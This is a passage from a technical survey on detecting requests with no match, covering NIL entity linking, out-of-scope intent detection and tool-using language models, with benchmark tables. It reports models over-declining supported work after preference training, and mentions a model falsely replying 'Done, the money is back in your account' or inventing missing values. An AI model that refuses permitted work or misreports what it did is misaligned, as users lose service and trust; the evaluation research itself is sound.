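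NIL accuracy also depends on the training data. When Zhu and colleagues removed all NIL examples from the training set, NIL accuracy fell sharply for every model, most of all for the bi-encoders. Restoring a quarter of the ordinary phrases brought it back to a reasonable level. Adding more made little difference to the cross-encoders but continued to improve the bi-encoders. Training on missing entities alone gave worse results than training on both missing entities and ordinary phrases. A team building an assistant may therefore need only a modest number of unmatched examples, provided they cover both near misses and remarks that ask for nothing.

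### NIL as one of the candidates

A linker can also put NIL on the shortlist and score it alongside the entries. This removes the problem with normalised scores, because each candidate's score is now relative to NIL as well as to the other candidates. If NIL had a fixed raw score of 0 in the example above, the best candidate for the first mention would get 87% and NIL 12%. For the second mention, the best candidate would get 27% and NIL 73%.

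For each mention, the model computes a score for NIL. It needs training examples labelled NIL to learn when that score should be high. It also needs text to represent NIL, since a cross-encoder compares texts and NIL has no name or description.

Dong and colleagues developed this approach in 2023 in a linker called BLINKout, which extends BLINK as follows:

1. The bi-encoder treats each synonym of an entry as a separate item. "Slow heart beat" can therefore lead to "bradycardia", and each entry keeps the score of its best synonym.
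2. NIL replaces the last candidate on the shortlist, unless it is already there.
3. The cross-encoder reads the mention with each candidate's name, synonyms and definition, and scores the pair. NIL is represented by a special token, a symbol reserved for this purpose, whose meaning the model learns during training.
4. The linker normalises the scores across the whole list, including NIL, and chooses the highest.

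In some experiments, Dong and colleagues also trained the model to judge from the mention and its context alone whether the answer is NIL. They call this joint training.

Before the model had seen any NIL examples, F1 for NIL on the hospital notes was 76.5% with the reserved token and 52.3% with the ordinary word "NIL". Adding the definition "It is a NIL option" to the word lowered F1 to 25.6%. The researchers recommend a token that does not occur in normal language, so that the model cannot confuse it with other vocabulary. Training the reserved token on labelled NIL mentions raised F1 from 76.5% to 86.6%.

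Dong and colleagues compared BLINKout with other methods on five datasets. These are the F1 scores for NIL, where the last column shows the better of the two final versions, with and without joint training:

| Data | Share of NIL in the test set | No candidate found (handwritten rules) | Threshold (BLINK with synonyms) | Separate classifier | BLINKout with BERT | BLINKout, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
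| Hospital notes (ShARe/CLEF 2013) | 32.3% | 88.5% | 75.3% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 90.9% |
| Medical abstracts, 20% of entries deleted | 20.8% | 76.7% | 53.4% | 55.7% | 64.7% | 79.8% |
| Medical abstracts, 10% of entries deleted | 7.8% | 52.5% | 34.8% | 24.2% | 42.3% | 61.6% |
| Medical abstracts, 2014 vocabulary | 5.2% | 41.9% | 30.5% | 16.1% | 48.2% | 79.0% |
| NILK sample | 1.5% | 12.2% | 23.8% | 3.5% | 33.0% | 47.8% |

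The best version of BLINKout had the highest F1 on all five datasets. But with the general-purpose BERT model, it scored lower than the handwritten rules on three of the four medical datasets. Part of its final advantage on the medical datasets comes from SapBERT, a language model trained on medical terms, which added 3 to 19 percentage points. Synonyms added 2 to 14 points on the medical datasets but only 0.4 on the NILK sample, where few entries have synonyms and the test entries never appear in training.

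The length of the shortlist also had a large effect. On the NILK sample, F1 rose from 33.0% to 44.9% when the linker considered 50 candidates instead of four. Precision rose from 21.4% to 33.0%, while recall hardly changed. This is probably because the four-candidate list often left out the correct entry, so the linker returned NIL for mentions that had one. However, longer lists take more time. On the hospital notes, the linker took 0.06 seconds per mention with ten candidates and 0.57 seconds with 150.

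Joint training usually increased recall but lowered precision. On the abstracts with 10% of the entries deleted, recall rose from 65.2% to 75.5% and precision fell from 58.4% to 47.0%. For example, without joint training, BLINKout linked the mention "decreased HR" to "bradycardia" with a score of 0.989. With joint training, it returned NIL with a score of 0.947, which is a false rejection.

BLINKout's F1 for NIL was about 91% on the hospital notes but only 45% to 48% on the NILK sample. One reason is that NIL mentions are so rare in NILK that wrongly returning NIL for even a small share of the other mentions produces more wrong NIL answers than right ones. In the version with an F1 of 44.9%, the linker returned NIL for only about 2% of the mentions that had an entry, but this produced about 225 errors, compared with 111 correctly identified NIL mentions. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation,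 because F1 was 79.0% on the abstracts with the 2014 vocabulary, where 5.2% of the mentions were NIL, but only 61.6% on those with 10% of the entries deleted, where the share was higher. Deleting entries at random may leave closely related entries in the vocabulary, which Dong and colleagues mention among the hardest cases.

### A separate yes-or-no classifier

The linker can also choose its best candidate and then pass it to a second model that accepts or rejects the link. *Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data* (2025) describes such a system for chat messages in criminal investigations. BLINK's bi-encoder ranks the candidates, and a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, gives the top link a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. In one example, the classifier rejects the links for "steve brown", "steve" and "Tom", who are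 not in the knowledge base, and accepts the link for "Boston".

A classifier can use evidence that the ranking does not contain. Sevgili and colleagues note that some systems also check whether a separate name-finding tool recognises the mention as a name, which should help with phrases like "the householder". The main weakness is that the classifier judges only one link. If the correct entry is second on the list, the classifier can correctly reject the first candidate and still wrongly return NIL.

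This method needs labelled examples of both correct links and NIL mentions, and it works poorly when one kind is rare. Dong and colleagues tested a classifier that used BLINKout's internal representations. On the NILK sample, it found 61.4% of the NIL mentions, but its precision was 1.8%, compared with 1.5% for declaring mentions NIL at random.

### Linkers built on large language models

Graciotti and colleagues observed in 2025 that most leading linkers still assumed every mention had an entry, and named ReFinED, which includes NIL among the candidates, as the exception. Adding a NIL option is easier with a large language model because a developer can describe it in the prompt.

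The model should choose from a list of existing entries, because it may invent an identifier when it writes one from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), Born, Kambhatla and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 for codes from a medical vocabulary, and between 11% and 19% of the codes did not exist. When the models chose from five retrieved candidates, they gave almost no invented codes. However, a model can still choose the wrong entry from a list.

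Polat and colleagues gave language models 16 candidates and the option "None of the candidates". They tested whether a model notices that every candidate is wrong, but only in cases where the correct entry existed and retrieval had missed it. Their results therefore don't measure whether a model recognises a gap in the knowledge base. Keyword search missed the correct entry for 9.6% of the mentions. Averaged over nine datasets, GPT-5.4-mini chose "none" in 45.3% of these cases, and 75.0% of its "none" answers were correct. Qwen3-32B chose "none" in more of these cases, 51.9%, but a smaller share of its "none" answers, 63.0%, were correct. Both had an average F1 of 53.8%.

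Better retrieval made the remaining cases harder to detect. A trained retriever missed the correct entry for only 4.9% of the mentions, but GPT-5.4-mini detected 35.0% of these cases, with a precision of 59.1%. Polat and colleagues point out that the trained retriever's candidates are often more similar to each other, which makes the choice harder. This suggests that a better search over an assistant's tools could overlook fewer suitable tools but return unsuitable ones that look more plausible.

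Santini and colleagues tested NIL prediction directly, on historical texts in six languages. They compared two ways of prompting a language model. The first resembles treating NIL as a candidate, since a single prompt asks the model to choose a candidate or return an empty answer. The second resembles using a separate classifier, since one prompt asks whether any candidate matches and, only if the answer is yes, another asks which one.

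Santini and colleagues conclude that the single prompt biases the model towards choosing a candidate, and that two prompts work better when NIL is common. Their results only partly support this. Two prompts raised the overall F1, which covers both links and NIL, from 67.2% to 72.3% on English newspapers from the HIPE-2020 dataset. The single prompt was slightly better on the dataset's German and French newspapers, and it was also better on AJMC, a set of commentaries on classical works in which NIL is rare.

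The following figures are for NIL alone and use the best configuration for each set of texts. The share of NIL covers all languages in the dataset.

| Texts | Share of NIL in the dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPE-2020 newspapers, English | 26% | 69.8% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| MHERCL music periodicals, English | 29% | 58.8% | 80.3% | 67.9% |
| NewsEye newspapers, French | 43% | 83.9% | 56.2% | 67.3% |
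| NewsEye newspapers, Swedish | 43% | 67.9% | 18.4% | 28.9% |
| AJMC commentaries, German | 2.4% | 10.3% | 42.9% | 16.7% |

This study used different models for different languages, so the low recall in Swedish may be due to the model, Gemma-3-27B, as well as to the language. Neither this study nor the one by Polat and colleagues included the largest language models available in 2026, which may do better.

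Santini and colleagues examined 100 answers marked wrong and found that the linker had identified the right entity in 18 of them. In most of those cases, the mention was labelled NIL in the dataset, but Wikidata now has an entry for it. NIL labels can therefore go out of date as a knowledge base grows.

Santini and colleagues also tried to save computing time by using the language model only for difficult mentions. If the retriever's best score reached a threshold, the linker accepted that candidate without running the model. This worked well on some of the newspapers, which mention many famous people and places that appear in the retriever's training data. With two prompts, it raised F1 from 64.7% to 66.2% on the French texts in NewsEye. On the Italian music periodicals, which mention many obscure musicians, it lowered F1 from 69.8% to 62.9%. Santini and colleagues attribute the loss to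 the retriever's less reliable scores for little-known entities, which let the linker accept some wrong candidates that the model might have rejected.

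## Detecting out-of-scope requests in assistants with a fixed list of intents

An intent classifier can usually score every intent on its list, so unlike an entity linker, it has no retrieval step that could miss the right one. In most public datasets released before 2019, every request belonged to some intent, so they could not be used to measure how well a classifier detects requests that match none. Larson and colleagues then released CLINC150, which includes such requests and which most later studies use.

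### The CLINC150 dataset

CLINC150 contains 22,500 requests for 150 supported intents in ten domains, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests. To learn what people ask for, Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers to write questions and commands on a given topic for an assistant, then grouped the results into intents by hand. They collected more requests by asking workers to rephrase a request or respond to a scenario, so that each intent had 100 requests for training, 20 for validation (choosing settings such as thresholds) and 30 for testing.

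The out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", came from two sources. Some were mistakes in which a worker tried to write a request for a particular intent, but the result matched none of the 150. Workers wrote the others in response to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four requests from any one prompt. Only about 69% of the responses to these prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew the whole list of intents had to check them. The test set has 1,000 out-of-scope requests, and the standard training set has 100, or 250 in a variant called OOS+.

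Larson and colleagues tried three schemes, each with a counterpart in entity linking. Adding "out of scope" as a 151st class corresponds to putting NIL on the shortlist, and a minimum probability corresponds to a minimum score. The third scheme has two stages and resembles the separate yes-or-no classifier, except that the yes-or-no decision comes first. The results for BERT, the most accurate classifier on supported requests, were as follows:

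| Scheme | Out-of-scope examples in training | Accuracy on supported requests | Recall on out-of-scope requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | None | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Two stages | 250, with only 1,000 supported requests | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Two stages | 250, plus 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

Rasa, a toolkit for building assistants, had the highest out-of-scope recall of any system, 66.0%, using an extra class and 250 examples. Its accuracy on supported requests was 90.9%, which was not the highest.

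More out-of-scope examples helped, but for BERT the Wikipedia sentences were a poor substitute, presumably because they are so unlike requests. The threshold needed no out-of-scope examples in training, but its results were erratic. Rasa's recall with a threshold fell from 31.2% to 1.0% when each intent had 50 training requests instead of 100. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the best validation score over all intents, but the validation set had 100 out-of-scope requests and 3,000 supported ones, which probably favoured thresholds that rarely rejected anything.

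### Drawing a region around each intent

Collecting out-of-scope examples takes a lot of effort, so many later methods are designed to work without them. These methods use an encoder, a model that turns each request into a vector, to place requests with the same intent close together. They then learn a region around each group and reject any request that falls outside every region.

Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, use a ball for each region, meaning all points within a certain radius of a centre:

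1. They fine-tune BERT to tell the known intents apart, then use it to turn every training request into a vector.
2. The average of an intent's vectors becomes its centre.
3. The method learns a radius for each intent. Training requests outside the ball push the radius outwards, and those inside pull it inwards.
4. If a new request lies outside every ball, the system rejects it. Otherwise, it chooses the intent with the nearest centre.

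The third step minimises the average of |‖z − c‖ − Δ|, the gap between the radius Δ and the distance from each training request's vector z to the centre c. This average is smallest when Δ is the median distance, which would leave half of the intent's own training requests outside the ball. The published scores on supported requests look too high for that, so training presumably stops while the balls are still larger.

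Suppose a bank's assistant supports two intents, "transfer money" with a radius of 2.0 and "check balance" with a radius of 1.5. The distances below are invented.

| Request | Distance from "transfer money" | Distance from "check balance" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send £50 to Amira" | 0.8 | 5.2 | Transfer money |
| "I owe Dad £20 for the tickets, sort it" | 1.7 | 5.5 | Transfer money |
| "Take back the transfer I made this morning" | 1.4 | 4.6 | Transfer money (false acceptance) |
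| "Book me a hotel in Leeds" | 8.8 | 9.1 | Reject |

The hotel request is far from both centres, so the method rejects it easily. The request to take back a transfer is a near miss and falls inside the ball, because the encoder has only learned to tell transfers from balance checks, for which the direction of the money doesn't matter. Reducing the radius to 1.3 would exclude the near miss, but it would also exclude the request to pay Dad. *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022), which presents a successor to this method, describes the same trade-off, in which a larger ball accepts more requests with known intents but also more with unknown ones.

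Experiments confirm that distance detects unrelated requests much better than near misses. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on the internal vectors of the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. When the out-of-scope texts came from an unrelated dataset, a standard distance measure scored them higher than supported texts more than 99.9% of the time. When they split the 77 intents of BANKING77 into 38 supported and 39 unsupported ones, the figure fell to 67.1%, where guessing gives 50%. To catch 95% of the unsupported banking requests, the detector would have to reject 82.6% of the supported ones. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) reports a similar gap and attributes it to the large overlap in a model's internal activity for closely related intents.

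Li and colleagues did much better with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the vectors from whichever layer of the model best separates in-scope from out-of-scope requests. It raised the 67.1% to 95.8% and cut the false rejections from 82.6% to 18.2%. But the probe needs out-of-scope examples for training, and on BANKING77 these apparently came from the same 39 intents as the test requests. The vectors can therefore be used to tell near misses from supported requests, but a team has to know roughly which near misses to expect.

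A single ball may also fit an intent poorly, since people can phrase the same intent in quite different ways. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, give each intent two centres and use an encoder with only 22 million parameters. With three quarters of BANKING77's intents known, their F1 for unknown requests was 86.5%, compared with 67.3% for the single-ball method. But their method had a lower F1 on known intents (70.3% compared with 86.4%) and lower overall accuracy (77.8% compared with 81.4%).

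Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the small models that choose the intent once a request has passed the boundary check, but the boundaries may also contribute. On CLINC150, each radius is the average distance plus half a standard deviation. If the distances are roughly normal, about 31% of a cluster's training requests fall outside its boundary, although some of these may fall inside a neighbouring region.

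### Giving a language model the list

A large language model can detect out-of-scope requests from a prompt, without defining a region for each intent. *Beyond the Known*, for example, uses a prompt that contains the list of supported intents and an instruction to return the matching label, or "unknown" if there is none.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the 150 intents of CLINC150 and an out-of-scope option, but no examples. They compared it with RoBERTa, which they trained on 15,000 supported and 250 out-of-scope requests.

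| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on supported requests | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Recall on out-of-scope requests | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| F1 on out-of-scope requests | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy on all requests | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Median response time | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |
| Price per 1,000 requests | None beyond running the model | $0.25 |

RoBERTa's recall on out-of-scope requests is almost the same as the 59.2% BERT reached in 2019 with the same scheme and number of out-of-scope examples. Haiku caught far more out-of-scope requests but made more errors on supported ones. The published recall and F1 imply that Haiku wrongly declined about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests, and RoBERTa about ten. Most of Haiku's other errors on supported requests, more than 300, must therefore have been choices of the wrong intent.

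The near tie in overall accuracy depends on the share of out-of-scope requests in the test set, which is 18%. If each model's accuracy on in-scope and out-of-scope requests stayed the same, Haiku would lead whenever more than about 20% of requests were out of scope. At 5%, RoBERTa would be right on 94% of requests and Haiku on 89%. These figures count every error equally, but a bank would consider some errors worse than others.

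A prompt is also easier to update than a trained classifier. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two lists of 75 and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% on the first list and 0% on the second, because it can only output labels it was trained on. With a prompt, Haiku scored about 94% on both lists. A bank could therefore support a new intent, such as reversing a transfer, by adding a line to the prompt.

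Smaller models may not be good enough to replace a trained classifier in this way. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 freely downloadable models with up to nine billion parameters. Without training examples, their average accuracy was 46.8% on CLINC150 and 38.8% on BANKING77, where no model exceeded 80%. The prompts offered only the supported intents, so these figures don't measure how well the models would use a "none" option. The averages also include some very small models and some that were not trained to follow instructions.

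### Sending only uncertain requests to a large model

An assistant costs less to run if a small classifier handles the easy requests and passes the rest to a language model. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) proposed running the classifier several times on each request with random parts switched off. If the predictions vary a lot, the request goes to the language model.

Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, built a version of this for a commercial assistant with tens of thousands of interactions a day. The small classifier is DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, which assigns an intent to every request. A second component checks how well it can reconstruct the request's vector from patterns in the training data. If the error is large, the system sends the request to Llama 3.1-8B, along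 with descriptions of the three intents DistilBERT ranked highest. Llama then picks one of the three or "out of scope".

Five training requests per intent were enough to fine-tune Llama, and no real out-of-scope requests were needed. Each request appears twice in the training data, once with DistilBERT's candidate intents and the correct answer, and once with three wrong intents and the answer "out of scope".

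On 6,492 real requests from the assistant's users, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8% when every request went to Llama. Precision stayed near 51%, so the system could have handled about half of the requests it declined. Some of these errors may occur because DistilBERT leaves the correct intent off its list of three, so Llama can only choose a wrong one or decline.

Routing hardly affected the overall F1 on these requests. It was 85.0% when every request went to Llama and between 85.2% and 85.7% at the three routing thresholds. However, the system can only decline requests that reach Llama. On a public dataset from a fitness supplement shop, the threshold that routed the fewest requests to Llama sent only 70% of the out-of-scope ones, so the system accepted the other 30%. The threshold that routed the most sent 96%.

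Conversations with several speakers are harder, partly because the meaning of a remark depends on what others have just said. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) trained five copies of BERT on ten examples per intent, with the three preceding remarks as context. When the copies' predictions differed too much, a language model classified the remark instead. In one version, its prompt listed only the intents BERT rated most probable, up to a combined probability of 85%. In conversations between visitors and a hospital's receptionist robot, this halved the list and kept the correct intent on it slightly more than 90% of the time.

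The hospital test was small. The published percentages correspond to 133 supported remarks and 27 out-of-scope ones, with these results:

| System | Supported remarks assigned correctly | Out-of-scope remarks caught |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 67 of 133 | 23 of 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B alone | 119 of 133 | 7 of 27 |
| Both, full list of intents | 121 of 133 | 6 of 27 |
| Both, shortened list | 122 of 133 | 9 of 27 |

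BERT caught most of the out-of-scope remarks but also declined many supported ones. Judging from the published F1, it declined about 86 of the 160 remarks, 63 of them supported. The system then routed uncertain remarks to a language model, which usually assigned them an intent and so reversed most of BERT's correct rejections. The same happened with dialogues from television shows, where F1 for out-of-scope remarks fell from 49.4% with BERT alone to 29.5% with the combination and the shortened list. Human annotators reached only 62.8%, so some of the labels are probably debatable.

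Castillo-López and colleagues found that putting BERT in front of Llama-3 70B cut the average time per remark from 4.0 seconds to 2.2. This was still slow compared with the five copies of BERT, which together took 0.065 seconds. Routing is therefore worthwhile only if the language model is better than the classifier at declining out-of-scope requests, and a team should measure this on its own requests first.

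### Tests that hide known intents

Studies of distance methods usually create their unknown requests by pruning, and the resulting scores can be misleading. *DROID* gives the composition of its test sets when a quarter of the intents are known and the rest are hidden. The sets also include CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, whatever the main dataset is:

| Test set | Known intents | Hidden intents | CLINC150 out-of-scope requests | F1 for unknown requests if a system declines everything |
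|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 1,140 | 3,360 | 1,200 | 88.9% |
| BANKING77 | 760 | 2,320 | 1,200 | 90.3% |
| StackOverflow | 1,500 | 4,500 | 1,200 | 88.4% |

*DROID* compares 13 methods on CLINC150 in this setting. Three have a lower F1 for unknown requests than a system that declines everything, and nine beat that system by less than five points. *DROID* itself reaches 98.6%. A system that declines everything would score zero on known intents, so F1 for unknown requests means little without F1 for known intents.

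The additions from CLINC150 also make the other two test sets easier. A third of the unknown requests in the BANKING77 test are general requests with little connection to banking. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues found such requests much easier to detect than requests for hidden banking intents. The BANKING77 test that Zhang, Xu and Lin used in 2020 had no such additions. The scores *DROID* gives for older methods seem to come from tests without the additions, which would exaggerate its lead on BANKING77.

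A further risk is that the hidden intents also appear in training. Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024) describe a forerunner of *DROID* in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*. They kept CLINC150's own out-of-scope examples out of training and validation, and used "unselected intents and synthetic outliers" instead. If the unselected intents are the ones in the test, the model was trained on other requests for them. It would then be learning to recognise particular unsupported intents, which is much easier than detecting that a request is unlike anything in its training data.

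Even without such a leak, hidden intents differ from what users send. In the CLINC150 test set, each hidden intent contributes 30 similar requests, whereas the collected out-of-scope requests cover many topics, with at most four from any prompt. Xu and colleagues found that the two kinds of request had different distributions of distance from the known intents, so a radius that works for one may be wrong for the other.

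The share of unknown requests in real traffic also varies widely between services. In a public dataset from a fantasy cricket company's chatbot, about 68% of the test requests are out of scope. The routing system of Zaera and colleagues had an F1 of about 59% for out-of-scope requests from its own users, while scores of 85% or more are common in tests with a quarter of the intents known. The systems and intents differ, but a team that has only a hidden-intent score should expect a lower score in use.

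## Whether language models decline when no tool fits

An intent classifier chooses from a list of labels, and its developers can add "out of scope" to that list. A language model with tools has no such label and instead writes text, which can be a tool call, a question, an answer or a statement that it cannot help. To judge how well a model handles unmatched requests, testers need to check both how often it calls a tool and what it writes when it doesn't.

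### From a tool description to a tool call

The developer describes each tool in the prompt, usually in JSON, a structured text format. A simplified description for the bank's assistant might be:

```
{"name": "transfer_money",
 "description": "Sends money from a customer's account to a payee",
 "required parameters": ["payee", "amount", "account"]}
```

The rest happens in four steps:

1. The model reads the tool descriptions, the developer's instructions and the customer's request as one text.
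2. It writes either an ordinary reply or a call, which consists of a tool's name and a value for each parameter.
3. If it writes a call, software outside the model runs the function and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the result, then replies or makes another call.

The model decides in step 2 whether to act, and usually no separate component scores the tools or applies a threshold. The software can reject a call that names a tool that does not exist or leaves out a required parameter. But these checks would not catch a call to `transfer_money` that includes a payee, an amount and an account, even if the customer wanted the money back.

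Ross and colleagues point out that the tools in the prompt can differ from those a model was trained on. A model that has learned to call a weather tool may try to call it in a customer service assistant that doesn't have one. The instructions also vary. Ross and colleagues told models without a standard prompt to use a tool only if it directly answers the question, while the standard prompt for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models says only that the model may call functions to help with the request.

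### The Berkeley irrelevance test

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public ranking from the University of California, Berkeley, mostly tests whether models write correct tool calls. Its irrelevance test gives a model a question and only tools that are useless for answering it. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026), the model passes if it either explains that the tools are irrelevant or writes ordinary text without a call.

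This test is easy to pass because the model only has to avoid calling a tool. If a customer asks to take back a transfer, "I can't do that" passes, but so does the false reply "Done, the money is back in your account". The questions are also fairly easy, because the tools often have little to do with them, as Ross and colleagues note. The test therefore resembles the one that gives intent classifiers unrelated requests, and it contains few requests that almost match a tool.

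According to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, the documentation of a toolkit for running such tests, the fourth version of BFCL has 240 irrelevance questions and another 884 in its "live" section. Only 16 questions test the opposite, simply whether the model makes a call when a tool is relevant, and EvalScope lists these as not counting towards the final score. Irrelevance makes up 10% of the overall score, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, an entry in an index of benchmarks. A model that never called a tool would get full marks for that 10% but fail the large sections on ordinary calls.

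In April 2026, Zeng and colleagues reported an average irrelevance score of 80.2% for leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, which means these models called a useless tool about one time in five. Open-source models averaged 62.5%. A year earlier, Ross and colleagues had reported 83.8% for GPT-4o, so there is no sign of much progress, although the two studies may have used different versions of the questions.

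### What models do instead of calling a tool

When2Call, which Ross and colleagues published in April 2025, records what a model does when it does not call a tool. They started from BFCL questions that people had written and kept those that need a tool, for example because they depend on live information or a database. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, then wrote variants of them. The finished test has 3,652 questions of three kinds:

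| Kind of question | Number | How it was made | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fits | 1,295 | The original question | Call the tool |
| A detail is missing | 1,062 | Mixtral removed the value of one required parameter | Ask for it |
| No tool fits | 1,295 | Mixtral wrote a related question that the tools cannot answer | Say that it cannot answer |

The questions in the last row are mostly near misses, because Mixtral wrote them to stay within the subject of the tools. Ross and colleagues checked 50 by hand and found none that the tools could answer, but noted nine other flaws, such as vague wording.

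The model can respond in one of the three ways in the table or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong in this test, since the model would have to make it up. For models that can be downloaded, Ross and colleagues wrote one response of each of the four kinds, calculated how probable each was under the model, and took the most probable as the model's choice.

This is what three of the models chose for the 1,295 questions that no tool fits:

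| Model | Called a tool | Asked a follow-up question | Answered directly | Said it could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.5% | 8.9% | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 36.9% | 46.3% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| xLAM 7B | 24.2% | 43.9% | 19.2% | 12.7% |

Qwen 2.5 72B would pass 63% of these questions under the BFCL rule, which only requires that the model not call a tool, but it gave the correct response to 4%. Its most common error was to ask for more information, which could not have helped.

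Qwen also asked a follow-up question in 64% of the cases where a detail really was missing, so it often treated the two situations alike. Llama 3.1 70B rarely asked in either case. When a detail was missing, it called the tool 95% of the time, so it invented the missing value.

Larger models were not consistently better. Across all three kinds of question, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) had an accuracy of 53.5%, compared with 49.2% for the largest (72 billion).

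Ross and colleagues could not obtain the necessary probabilities for OpenAI's models, so they let these models answer 300 of the questions freely and had GPT-4 Turbo sort the answers into the four behaviours. GPT-4o behaved correctly on 61.3% of the questions and GPT-4 Turbo on 64.3%. On BFCL's irrelevance test, GPT-4o scored 83.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 35.6%, so GPT-4 Turbo was far worse at avoiding irrelevant tools but slightly better at choosing the right behaviour. All of these models date from 2024, so the figures are not estimates for current models.

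### Training a model to decline

Ross and colleagues also used their method to produce training data, and tried it on an eight-billion-parameter model, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B. They compared three versions:

- The baseline learned from existing collections of tool calls.
- A second version also learned from When2Call examples with the correct response.
- A third version started from the baseline and went through preference training, in which the model sees a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and learns to favour the correct one.

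Half of the preference data contrasted a correct tool call with a damaged one, such as a call with a missing parameter or a wrong value. These pairs were meant to stop the model from losing its ability to call tools.

| Version | F1 on When2Call | BFCL irrelevance | BFCL ordinary calls | When2Call: declined when no tool fits | When2Call: called when a tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31.9% | 36.3% | 62.2% | 16.8% | 97.4% |
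| With When2Call examples | 49.4% | 61.0% | 57.5% | 40.2% | 88.3% |
| With preference training | 52.4% | 78.1% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 76.6% |

The F1 in the table is an average over the four behaviours. Direct answers are never correct here, so they contribute zero, and a model that gives even one cannot score above 75%. Averaged over the other three behaviours, F1 rose from 42.5% to 69.9% with preference training.

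On BFCL, preference training made the model much better at declining without any loss on ordinary calls, but the results on When2Call were less favourable. Of the 1,295 When2Call questions that a tool could answer, the baseline chose the call for 1,261 and the preference-trained version for only 992. The trained version declined 138 of them (false rejections), up from 7, and asked an unnecessary question for 148, up from 20.

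Some of this loss may come from how the models were tested. Ross and colleagues found that a test based on choosing between prewritten responses can underestimate models trained on When2Call, because these models have learned particular ways of phrasing a refusal or a question. The loss is still large enough that a team using this kind of training should measure false rejections on its own requests. Preference training also lowered the BFCL score for ordinary calls from 57.9% to 54.0% in the four-billion-parameter version of the model.

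Easier training examples had a similar drawback. When Ross and colleagues paired tools with unrelated questions at random and trained the smaller model not to call them, its When2Call results improved, but it no longer called tools often enough on BFCL.

### Questions that need no tool

A model can also call a tool when it could answer without one. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests this with 250 control questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The prompt includes tools for the subject, but the model should answer from its own knowledge. Another 750 questions require a tool.

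In the July 2026 results, 17 of the 19 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Grok 4.3, called a tool for at most 1.61% of the control questions. The other two, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, did so for 77.7% and 98.4%. Size does not explain the difference, because Qwen 2.5 72B made no unnecessary calls.

These controls are like the customer who says thank you, not the one who wants a transfer back. The correct response is to answer directly, so a model can pass without recognising that a request is beyond its tools. Qwen 2.5 72B illustrates the difference between the two abilities. It never called a tool on Soni's controls, but it chose one for 37% of the near misses in When2Call. The tests also differ in other ways, and Soni's prompt probably helped by explaining when to call a tool and when to answer directly.

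The 17 models that showed restraint on the controls still failed to make a valid call on 11.8% to 28.5% of the questions that required one.

Zeng and colleagues found more unnecessary calls when the tool was relevant to the question. They gave models arithmetic word problems, first without tools and then with them, and counted the calls each model made on problems it had solved at least half the time without tools. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per problem, Gemini 3 Pro 0.86 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.98. The average accuracy of the six leading models fell from 93.2% without tools to 86.4% with them.

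Part of that fall may be due to how the researchers chose the problems. They used the same runs that provided the accuracy without tools, so a model would tend to do worse the second time on problems it had solved partly by luck. An unnecessary tool call is also a different kind of error from a false acceptance. A calculator does serve a request for a sum, even if the model could have managed without it, and the call mainly wastes time and money.

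Zeng and colleagues attribute some of the tool overuse to training that rewards a model only for a correct final answer, however many tool calls it makes. When they also rewarded the model for making fewer calls, tool calls fell by 66.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model, without loss of accuracy.

### Tasks that become impossible partway through

The tests so far present a single question, but an assistant may discover only after several steps that it cannot fulfil a request. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with a simulated voice assistant for cars. The assistant must follow 19 policies and has 58 tools, including ones to open the sunroof, find a route and send an email. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays the driver.

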